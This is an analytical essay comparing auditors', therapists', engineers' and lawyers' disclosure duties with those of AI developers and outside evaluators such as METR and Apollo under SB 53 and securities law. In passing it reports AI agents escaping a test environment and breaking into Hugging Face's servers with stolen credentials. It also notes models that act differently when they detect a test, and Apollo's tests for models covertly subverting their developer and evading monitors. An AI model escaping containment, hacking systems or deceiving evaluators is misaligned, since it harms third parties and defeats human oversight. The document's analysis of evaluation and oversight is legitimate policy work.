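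Her parents sued, and in *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976) the California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim if they know, or by the standards of their profession should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. Justice Tobriner wrote that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins". Reasonable care might mean warning the victim, calling the police or taking some other step.

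Therapists found the ruling hard to apply because they cannot reliably predict violence and because warning someone carried legal risk. One psychiatrist who warned a potential victim was found liable for breach of confidentiality, according to *Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa 2006*. Mental health professionals lobbied for clearer rules, and 37 states had passed statutes by the time of that review. The statutes differ on whether they cover imminent or serious danger and on whether they require a warning or only permit one.

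Clear rules can also encourage therapists to do the minimum. *Tarasoff at Twenty-Five* points out that a warning always satisfies the statutes, and that none of them requires a therapist to have a dangerous patient committed. A therapist can therefore meet the legal duty with a phone call that leaves the victim frightened but not much safer.

### Engineers

The code of the US National Society of Professional Engineers requires engineers to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". If a client or employer overrules an engineer's judgement and endangers life or property, the engineer must notify that client or employer and any other appropriate authority. Engineers must also keep clients' secrets, except when the law or the code itself requires disclosure.

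The society's ethics board applied these rules in a 1989 case. An owner who wanted to sell an occupied apartment building hired an engineer to check its structure and asked for a confidential report. The structure was sound, but the owner confided that the electrical and mechanical systems broke safety codes. The engineer warned the owner of the danger and briefly mentioned the conversation in the report, but told nobody else. The board concluded that the engineer should have gone to the public authorities.

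An auditor in that position would have asked how the faults affected the accounts, but the engineer had to ask whether they could hurt the tenants, even though the tenants had not hired him and the faults were outside the job he had agreed to do. This is close to Goodin's view that responsibility comes from other people's vulnerability. But the code offers engineers little protection, so one who loses a client or a job over such a report has to depend on whatever whistleblower laws apply.

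### Lawyers

Lawyers keep secrets more strictly, because people need to discuss their legal problems candidly. In *Spaulding v. Zimmerman* (1962), David Spaulding, a young passenger injured in a car crash in Minnesota, sued the drivers. A doctor working for the defence found a life-threatening aneurysm that Spaulding's own doctors had missed. The defence lawyers didn't tell him and settled the case for $6,500. The Minnesota Supreme Court upheld a decision to cancel the settlement, but it found that the lawyers had no duty to tell Spaulding about the aneurysm.

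Under the American Bar Association's current model rules, which most states have adopted in some form, those lawyers could tell him but would not have to. A lawyer may reveal a client's secrets to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury. Since 2003, the rules have also allowed a lawyer to do so to prevent or repair serious financial harm from a crime or fraud, if the client used the lawyer's services to commit it. A few states require disclosure in some cases. In New Jersey, a lawyer must tell the authorities when this is necessary to stop a client from committing a crime or fraud likely to cause death, serious injury or substantial financial loss.

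After Enron, Congress told the SEC, in section 307 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, to write extra rules for lawyers who advise public companies on securities matters. Under those rules, a lawyer who finds evidence of a material violation must report it "up the ladder", first to the company's chief legal officer and then, if the response is inadequate, to the audit committee, another committee of independent directors or the full board.

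Going outside the company is optional. The lawyer may tell the SEC to prevent a violation that would seriously harm the company or its investors financially, or to repair the damage if the violation involved the lawyer's own work. In 2002 the SEC proposed that outside lawyers whose warnings went unheeded should sometimes have to resign and tell the SEC that they had resigned for professional reasons. Many lawyers objected to this "noisy withdrawal" rule, and the SEC never adopted it.

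A company can also set up a special committee of directors to receive these reports, and a lawyer who reports to it need not follow the matter further. PolicyRisk's summary of an SEC notice gives an estimate that about 346 of 11,484 companies, or 3 per cent, have such a committee or will create one.

| Professional and rule | Trigger | Who must or may learn of it | Required or allowed? | Protection for the professional |
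|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor, section 10A | An illegal act that materially affects the accounts and that directors have not dealt with | Managers, audit committee and board, then the SEC | Required | No private lawsuits over the findings in a report to the SEC |
| Accountant, NOCLAR | A known or suspected breach of a law important to the accounts or the business | Managers and directors, then possibly a public authority | A response is required, but telling an authority is only allowed | Depends on the country |
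| Therapist, state law after *Tarasoff* | Serious or imminent danger of violence, often to an identifiable victim | Usually the victim or the police | Required in some states, allowed in others | Many statutes protect therapists who warn in good faith |
| Engineer, professional society's code | A client or employer overrules the engineer and endangers life or property | The client or employer and the appropriate authority | Required | None in the code |
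| Lawyer, section 307 | Evidence of a material violation by a public company | Chief legal officer, then directors, then possibly the SEC | Required inside the company, allowed outside it | No private lawsuits under the rule, and no state discipline for complying in good faith |
| Lawyer, model rules | Likely death or serious injury, or serious financial harm from a crime or fraud that used the lawyer's services | Anyone who needs to know to prevent the harm | Allowed, though some states require it | An exception to the duty of confidentiality |

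Section 10A is unusual in requiring disclosure to a public authority when the harm is purely financial. Burger's contrast between auditors and lawyers helps justify this requirement.

### Do clients hide things from professionals who may report them?

In *Arthur Young*, Judge Feinberg feared that companies would be less frank with auditors whose notes the IRS could read. Justice Clark, dissenting in *Tarasoff*, similarly predicted that patients would avoid treatment or hold back their violent thoughts. Therapists would then lose the chance to help them, so the duty to protect others could lead to more violence.

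The economist Griffin Edwards tested this prediction in *Doing Their Duty* (2014), using the fact that states adopted different duty-to-warn laws at different times. Edwards compared the change in a state's homicide rate after it adopted a law with the change over the same period in states that did not. This controls for permanent differences between states and for trends that affect the whole country equally. Edwards found that laws requiring a warning raised the homicide rate by 5 per cent.

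If the rate is per 100,000 people, as is usual, that would mean about 1,000 extra killings a year in a country of 250 million where every state had such a law. The estimate seems too large to accept without further evidence. If people who were in therapy, or would have been without the law, committed one homicide in ten, killings by this group would have to rise by half to raise the national rate by 5 per cent. Many states also passed their laws in the late 1980s, when the crack trade was driving up homicides in some cities far more than in others. Edwards reports that the result held under several checks, but one cannot tell from a state's homicide rate whether patients were avoiding therapists.

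Surveys of clinicians are more reassuring. James Beck, a psychiatrist who interviewed colleagues in the early 1980s about patients who had made threats, found that a warning seldom damaged treatment if the therapist had discussed it with the patient first, and did more harm if the therapist had not. Renée Binder and Dale McNiel surveyed trainee psychiatrists in the 1990s, and most of those who had given warnings thought that doing so had little effect on their relationship with the patient or even improved it. But these surveys were small, relied on the clinicians' own impressions and could not include the people Clark was worried about, who never sought treatment because of the law.

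The evidence is therefore mixed for therapists, and it applies only partly to auditors, because a public company must be audited whereas a man with violent thoughts can avoid therapy. Managers who are paying bribes have good reason to hide them from the auditor with or without section 10A. The rule is more likely to deter an employee who is unsure whether a payment is legal from asking the auditor about it.

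Section 10A also gives companies a reason to be frank that a patient may not have. The auditor reports to the SEC only if the directors fail to act, so a company that reveals a problem and fixes it can avoid a report. The auditor also always goes to the company first, just as Beck's therapists went to the patient first when their warnings caused the least harm. An escalation procedure for AI evaluators could copy both features, but some dangers would not leave a company enough time to fix the problem.

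## Do AI developers owe the public what an auditor owes?

An AI developer that publishes a risk report owes the public an honest account of its models. It cannot owe an auditor's independence, because it is the company under examination. It is more like the pump maker, which must publish accurate accounts and must not mislead the people who check them. American law requires much more of companies that sell securities to the public than the new state laws require of AI developers.

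### The argument by analogy

The case for treating developers like auditors starts from Burger's opinion in *Arthur Young*:

1. Anyone who certifies a report that outsiders depend on takes on a public responsibility.
2. A developer that publishes a risk report certifies its own models.
3. So the developer owes the public the fidelity that an auditor owes.

Outsiders depend on these reports. Details about AI and its risks have come mainly from the companies that build it (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Someone who wonders whether a model could help a terrorist make a nerve agent cannot safely test this, and cannot see the developer's own tests.

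The first premise is true if "public responsibility" means only honesty. But Burger was describing an outsider who certifies someone else's accounts. The pump maker's chief executive also vouches for the accounts, and investors rely on that. Yet nobody thinks the chief executive owes them "ultimate allegiance". The chief executive has to tell investors the truth while trying to make money for the company.

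The second premise uses "certify" in the chief executive's sense. An auditor who certifies accounts adds the opinion of someone with no stake in them, whereas a developer that certifies its own models repeats its own opinion more formally. The conclusion needs the auditor's sense, so it does not follow. The premises imply only that the developer must be truthful and careful.

### Can a company be independent of itself?

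One could reply that developers already do the auditor's job, because nobody else does it. The pump maker follows accounting standards that other people wrote, and an outsider checks its accounts. A developer often writes the safety standard, runs the tests and decides whether its model has passed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's standard for catastrophic risks, is a "voluntary framework", and three new versions took effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026. Some of the changes may have been minor, but the pump maker cannot change accounting standards at all.

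This is a good argument for having an outside examiner, but not for treating the developer as one. A developer that claimed to be as neutral as an auditor might even do harm, because readers would trust its reports more than they should.

A company can still give the people who check its models some independence from the people who build them. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, suggest a team that reports directly to the board and has wide access to internal information. They recognise that an in-house team raises more doubts about independence than an outside firm does, and they favour combining a chief auditor on staff with outside specialists.

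Anthropic has also tried to build some independence into its board. According to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose trustees have no financial interest in the company can elect a majority of the directors. But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from the first version of the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also doubts that the trust is really a safety body. Directors without shares may judge a risk report more coolly than founders would, but they are still responsible for the company's success.

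### What is left of the four grounds

The argument from invited reliance still holds despite the objection. A developer publishes a risk report partly to reassure people, so it must not reassure them falsely. This duty applies even if the developer has a stake in the report's conclusions, because people can reasonably rely on an interested party that tells them what it knows and how it knows it.

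The public's vulnerability supports a stronger duty for developers than for auditors. A developer built the dangerous model and can retrain it, restrict it or keep it off the market, whereas the pump maker's auditor was not responsible for the missing pumps and can only refuse to approve the accounts. The developer therefore has a duty to make the model safer as well as to describe it accurately, and owes this duty even to people who have never heard of risk reports.

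AI developers have hardly any equivalent of the auditor's public franchise. Congress required companies to buy audits and reserved the work for accountants, but no law requires anyone to buy a risk report or limits AI development to licensed firms. Developers can still owe the public a great deal for other reasons.

Voluntary undertaking is an awkward basis for a developer's duty to the public, because developers have made public promises but can rewrite them. California has given those promises some legal force by penalising large developers that do not follow their own published safety frameworks. The penalty makes the promises more reliable, but it also gives cautious lawyers a reason to recommend promising less. Accountants promised less in 1931, when they dropped the word "certify".

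### The developer as issuer

After Enron, Congress made managers answer personally for what their companies publish. Under section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the chief executive and chief financial officer of a public company must sign a certification with every annual and quarterly report. They certify that:

- they have reviewed the report
- as far as they know, it contains no materially untrue or misleading statement, and the accounts fairly present the company's position
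- they are responsible for the company's controls, have evaluated them within the past 90 days and have reported what they concluded
- they have told the auditor and the audit committee about significant weaknesses in the controls, and about any fraud, however small, by managers or by staff with an important role in those controls.

The third and fourth items would be the most useful for AI. A chief executive can sincerely believe a model is safe because bad news never reached the top of the company. Section 302 makes officers responsible for a system that reports such news to them, so ignorance is a weaker excuse.

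An AI version might have the chief executive and the head of safety certify each risk report, including the controls that detect dangerous behaviour. The law professor Stavros Gadinis considers monitoring the weakest part of Anthropic's approach. The company warns in its prospectus that its models have behaved differently when they detect a test, and that its monitoring does not cover every deployment (Gadinis 2026, *Berkeley Law professor*). An officer could not honestly certify such controls as fully effective, but could list the gaps and say what the company was doing about them.

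Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, its officers will have to sign ordinary section 302 certifications. These cover the information that securities law requires and the systems for collecting it, but they do not certify that the models are safe.

Section 303 bars a company's officers and directors, and anyone acting under their direction, from fraudulently influencing, coercing, manipulating or misleading an auditor in order to make the accounts materially misleading. When the SEC wrote its rule under this section in 2003, it gave examples of improper influence that included offering future employment, threatening to cancel other work and trying to have a partner removed from the audit. Only the SEC can enforce the section in civil cases.

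An equivalent rule for AI would prohibit a developer from giving an evaluator a weaker model than the one it plans to release, hiding failed tests, or threatening to withdraw access unless the evaluator softens a conclusion. A developer could obey this rule without being neutral about its own models.

Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) go further in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, arguing for standard AI disclosures like those companies make about their finances. Their project's research suggests that securities law alone will not produce them. The researchers examined more than 7,800 AI announcements that public companies filed with the SEC between 2022 and 2025. Roughly two-thirds were positive, and companies underreported risks and model failures, according to the Washington Journal of Law, Technology & Arts' *Is the SEC Ready for the AI IPO Era?* Most of the announcements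 were voluntary, so companies could choose what to mention.

### California and New York

California passed the first American law aimed specifically at the safety of the most advanced models, SB 53, in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text. The law applies to companies that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and puts extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. The law does not require them to use an outside evaluator.

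SB 53 bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also must not mislead people about whether they are following their own frameworks. A statement is exempt only if it was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest but careless statement can break the law. That is stricter than section 10(b), under which such a statement is not fraud.

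The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk has large gaps, however. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon. A false claim that a model never encourages suicide would normally fall outside the ban. The ban covers smaller developers too, but the section on penalties names only large ones.

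New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | Due in January 2027 |
| False statements | Banned, with the good-faith exception | The attorney general can sue over them |
| Deadline for reporting a serious safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
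| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| Who can sue for the penalty | Attorney general only | Attorney general only |

MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* noted New York's shorter deadline for reporting incidents when both laws were still bills. The deadline matters most for incidents that harm someone slowly, or that might happen again at another developer.

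A commenter on *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* objected that a ban on misleading statements encourages companies to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. This is a fair worry about interviews and blog posts, but it is less serious for new models, because large developers must publish something when they release one. Between releases, the public may learn little. Large developers must send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, by default every three months, but the state keeps these confidential. An analysis by the California Legislature shows that a late amendment added this secrecy. Other amendments added the good-faith exception and cut the top penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

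### What Anthropic had to tell investors

Anthropic filed a prospectus in October 2026 and sold shares to the public in November. It raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The risk section is 69,800 words long, more than four times as long as Meta's when it went public, based on figures in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

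Mowshowitz thinks the company, despite the length of its disclosure, played down the danger a good deal. But even a perfectly candid prospectus would only have to cover risks to investors. The SEC's rule requires companies to disclose the factors that make an investment "speculative or risky" (quoted in Broughel, Lohnes and Stickel, 2026, *Recent Cases Clarify When Risk Disclosures Trigger Liability*), so harm to other people counts only if it might cost investors money.

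Suppose a model gives bad medical advice that injures 200 people, and Anthropic expects to pay them $50 million. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts the company's revenue for July to September at just under $17 billion, so the payment would be about 0.3 per cent of that. Investors could reasonably regard the incident as immaterial unless it threatened the company's reputation or pointed to a wider problem, but the 200 people injured would still consider it material.

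Bhaskar Chakravorti, a business school dean, proposes filling this gap with a second document, a "Public Risk Statement" about harms to everyone else. *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) found that the prospectus mentions people's overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of human skills. Some of the article's other examples, such as a Dutch fraud-detection algorithm that wrongly flagged people, involve systems that Anthropic did not make. A public statement would therefore need rules for attributing harms to companies, much as accounting standards determine which debts go on each company's balance sheet.

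Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that doubles the speed at which AI capabilities improve. On 2 November, Anthropic also told investors in an amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that on 10 November, the company announced in another amendment that it had determined it met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models. A day earlier, in the technical report on its newest model, it had stated with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, as Zinner notes, but someone who read only the technical report would have missed the more important one.

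Anyone can read a prospectus online, but the law treats investors and the public differently when a company makes a false statement. People who bought shares in the offering can sue under section 11, and Anthropic could not defend itself by proving that it had investigated carefully, because that defence is available to auditors and directors but not to the issuer. The buyers could recover their losses up to the value of the offering, $81.3 billion. For a false statement to the public about catastrophic risk, California's attorney general could seek $1 million per violation, and SB 53 gives nothing to the people who were misled. The two sums are not strictly comparable, because the first compensates for actual losses and the second is a fine, but the larger liability gives a company more reason to check its prospectus carefully than its public statements about risk.

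AI laws and securities laws can reinforce each other. Cooley's *New state AI laws create dual misrepresentation risk* (2026) warns companies that they may be liable under both if their safety disclosures and SEC filings diverge. A developer that tells investors about a danger therefore takes a legal risk if it tells the public that the danger is remote.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Gadinis cites a Delaware ruling from July 2026, *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, which confirmed that directors of such companies have this duty. But under Delaware's statute, the directors owe no duty to the affected people themselves. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the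 balancing, and in a listed company they need 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. The company's periodic statement on how it has served the people it affects goes to shareholders, and the company can choose whether to publish it.

### The OpenAI dismissals

An issuer's duty goes beyond making accurate statements, because its auditor also needs to hear from employees. Under auditing standards, the auditor asks staff outside top management about the risk of fraud. A dispute at OpenAI raised the question of how freely an AI developer's employees may talk to an evaluator.

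In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that some of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. In October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

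*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports both sides' accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but did not describe what the researchers had done. Korbak wrote that the reason he was given was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety before its near-term corporate interests.

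Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation, that they had worked within the norms of the time, and that they were not the source of a leak to the press. They feared that former colleagues, unsure what was now allowed, would stop speaking openly.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right because neither side has published enough to establish what the rule was, whether the researchers knew it, and whether OpenAI had enforced it before. These facts matter because a developer may legitimately punish an employee who breaks a clear rule by sending trade secrets to an evaluator, just as a public company may punish one who is careless with files for its auditor.

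The dismissals could make OpenAI's staff more guarded even if OpenAI is right. METR would not know what they had stopped volunteering, which is the point Kline made about auditors and tax notes. A researcher who is unsure of the rules will probably answer METR's direct questions but may not mention a worrying test result that METR has not asked about.

A law like section 303 would not obviously help, because it covers pressure on the auditor, not how a company treats its own staff. SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of serious safety incidents. If such an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the person anyway. But the law protects only disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors and certain colleagues, not to an outside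 evaluator. The employee must also reasonably believe that the information reveals a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, so routine conversations with METR would rarely qualify.

In November OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which includes protocols for employees' discussions with outside assessors and for resolving disputes. Written rules are better than unwritten norms for both sides. They would protect assessors best if employees could answer any question within the agreed scope without asking permission, while the company controlled which documents could be taken off-site.

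### When the developer is the gatekeeper

Developers also resemble auditors when they control access to their models. If someone wants an AI model's help in planning a biological attack, the developer is a gatekeeper in Kraakman's sense, because it can refuse the request, close the account or decline to release the model at all. In this comparison, the user is the client, the developer is the paid professional, and the possible victims are the non-clients.

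In this comparison the developer judges its customers, as the auditor does, whereas the argument from risk reports requires it to judge itself. It may have to turn away customers' money to protect strangers. Anthropic did so on a large scale in spring 2026, when it withheld its Mythos model from general release and gave it only to selected users. In a letter that Gadinis quotes, the founders wrote that holding back their most capable model until it had satisfactory safeguards meant "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors". The claim comes from a document written to sell shares, but withholding a product that customers want does cost money.

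Some of Kraakman's conditions for making gatekeepers liable fit this role better than others. The misconduct is grave, and a terrorist who expects to die will not fear prison. A developer has some private reason to prevent an attack, but it would bear only part of the harm. But if one developer refuses a user, the user can try another, or download a model whose weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) are public. Refusal works best when only one or two developers' models have the ability the user wants.

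Detection is also hard because dangerous users are rare. Suppose a developer has 10 million users, ten of whom want to build a weapon, and its filter catches nine of the ten but wrongly blocks one innocent user in a thousand. The filter then blocks about 10,000 innocent people to stop nine dangerous ones. Many of the 10,000 might be biologists or doctors with good reasons for asking. Blocking that many people may be justified to prevent biological weapons, but it would be hard to justify for minor fraud.

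The gatekeeper's duty can also conflict with the issuer's. If a developer discovers a prompt that makes its model give instructions for a nerve agent, candour is a reason to tell the public about the weakness, but publishing the prompt would help attackers. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) warns that secrecy about safety measures and testing makes it hard to check developers' claims or hold them liable for harm. SB 53 lets a developer redact its published documents to protect public safety, trade secrets or security, provided it explains the nature of each redaction as far as it safely can and keeps the full text for five years. A developer could misuse this exception to hide an embarrassing test result, and readers could not tell unless someone outside the company had seen the full text.

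## To whom do outside AI evaluators answer today?

In late 2026, an evaluator working inside an AI developer is bound mainly by its agreement with that developer. The developer chooses the evaluator, decides what it may see, and can usually remove evidence from what the evaluator publishes. No American law gives the evaluator a duty to the public, and no regulator inspects its files. METR can publish its conclusions about Anthropic without the company's approval and can tell readers that evidence is missing, but Anthropic granted those rights and could refuse them for the next evaluation.

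### METR's terms at Anthropic

METR is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that split off from the Alignment Research Center, another non-profit, in 2023. The terms of its work have varied from job to job. In February and March 2026, it ran a pilot study of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

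Anthropic had more control over a review that METR published on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto the whole review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers made minor changes after its comments but kept all their conclusions. A veto can mislead the public even if every published review is honest. If a developer commissioned ten reviews and vetoed the four unfavorable ones, readers would see six favorable reviews and wouldn't know the others existed.

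Jurkovic and colleagues had agreed to those terms before Anthropic announced a more generous arrangement on 15 October. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". The team has six members, and Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company provides their equipment and desks and can still require them to redact some sensitive findings.

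METR's most detailed published work at Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October, on terms described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, who worked about 1,100 hours in total. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no fee, but Anthropic gave it free tokens (the units in which developers measure and sell the use of their models), which METR used mostly to analyse data.

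Anthropic could turn down individual requests for information. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received access to the company's unreleased models, so it worked from records and interviews. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, before METR had reached any conclusion.

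An auditor in that position would ordinarily disclaim an opinion. METR had no rule to follow, so it disclosed the dropped check and published the rest.

### How fast is Anthropic's research speeding up?

METR published two reports on 5 November. The longer one, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. The answer is relevant to Anthropic's safety threshold for AI that doubles the speed of progress.

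METR's main public evidence is an index that combines many test scores into one measure of a model's ability. Anthropic maintains the index, which is its own version of one from the research group Epoch AI. METR's main estimate is that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Measure | Current speed compared with the earlier period |
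|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main estimate | 1.9 times (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other reasonable ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same analysis with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR said the lower figure of 1.4 may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because the company does less than its competitors to tune its models to tests. All these figures cover well-specified tasks, and METR was unsure how far they apply to messier work.

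METR was confident that Anthropic's computing power had not grown fast enough to explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of it. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as before, AI accounts for 0.8 of the extra 1.0, and alone would have raised the speed to 1.8 times the old rate. That is so close to the threshold of a doubling that METR's evidence is not enough to show which side Anthropic was on.

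METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers saw "signs of life". According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

### The two versions of the August report

METR's second report reviewed what Anthropic had told the public three months earlier. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which came out in August, has a long public version in which Claude, the company's own model, reviews part of the risk assessment. Anthropic wrote there that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It also disclosed that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code it added to its products, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported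 at the time.

METR could also read the private version, in which Anthropic was less certain. According to Brinsa, the company's central estimate was just under two, and it thought the true figure was more likely lower than higher. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

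The public sentence was Anthropic's best guess, so it was not plainly false. But the company left out its doubt about whether it had already passed a limit in its safety policy. The omission was probably material by an auditor's standard, because the small difference in speed between 1.97 and 2 matters a great deal for the policy.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This resembles an auditor's qualified opinion, except that METR's review came out about twelve weeks after the August report, whereas investors receive the auditor's opinion with the accounts.

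Three days before METR published, Anthropic warned investors that it might soon meet the threshold. METR had finished its work inside the company by then and may have influenced the warning, but the dates alone don't establish that it did.

### What METR could say about the missing evidence

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from both reports. METR could say whether Anthropic had used that right and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material. In the longer report, METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The missing items included key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Some were hard to describe without revealing non-public information.

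Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a good reason for anyone worried about how fast AI is advancing. A company would also want to withhold such information for commercial reasons, and readers cannot tell how much each motive contributed. METR admitted that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

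Investors do not see an auditor's evidence either, but they trust the opinion partly because other people can check the auditor. PCAOB inspectors read the files, plaintiffs can obtain them in a lawsuit, and the Supreme Court let the IRS obtain Arthur Young's files. Nobody has a comparable routine right to see METR's evidence. A second team could not repeat METR's analysis from what METR published. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, told TechCrunch that repeatable tests matter as well as access, EconoTimes reported.

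Congress could subpoena the evidence from Anthropic, as the journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepted the redactions as necessary to get any report, but endorsed Piper's proposal. A subpoena would let lawmakers see the evidence without Anthropic revealing it to competitors. But it would happen only once, while PCAOB inspectors examine the biggest audit firms every year.

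### Accenture and the problem of payment

Anthropic pays a different evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the agreement the two companies announced in September. Accenture's staff will work inside Anthropic, attack its newest models to find weaknesses, assess whether the models behave as intended and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years.

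Accenture is also a big customer of Anthropic, with the largest deployment of its programming tool, Claude Code. American rules on auditor independence let an auditor buy a client's products as an ordinary consumer but bar closer business relationships.

Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should hold no shares in the developer and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture probably meets the financial part. Even if all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture in fees, the $200 million a year would be about 0.3 per cent of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. But Enron was a similarly small client for Arthur Andersen as a whole, and the partner in charge of its audit still depended on it. Whoever is in charge of the Anthropic account at Accenture could depend on Anthropic in the same way.

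Anthropic said in the same announcement that evaluators should be funded from a common pool or by government, and that it was paying them directly because neither source existed yet. This is a fair excuse for starting that way, but Anthropic also concedes the main objection to client payment, an objection the accounting profession resisted for decades.

### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September to match Anthropic and give evaluators employee-level access. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements giving Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce some of the resources its own researchers use, including training data, source code and unfinished versions of models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the access falls short of Altman's pledge. He also reports that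 former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

Apollo has published the clearest terms. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and examine whether models could covertly work against their developer. They will test four claims:

1. Training did not reward models for subverting their developer's intentions.
2. Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI was using them internally.
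4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions. OpenAI may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

The terms for interviews are stricter. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week. If the logs do not show this and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and how this limits Apollo's conclusions.

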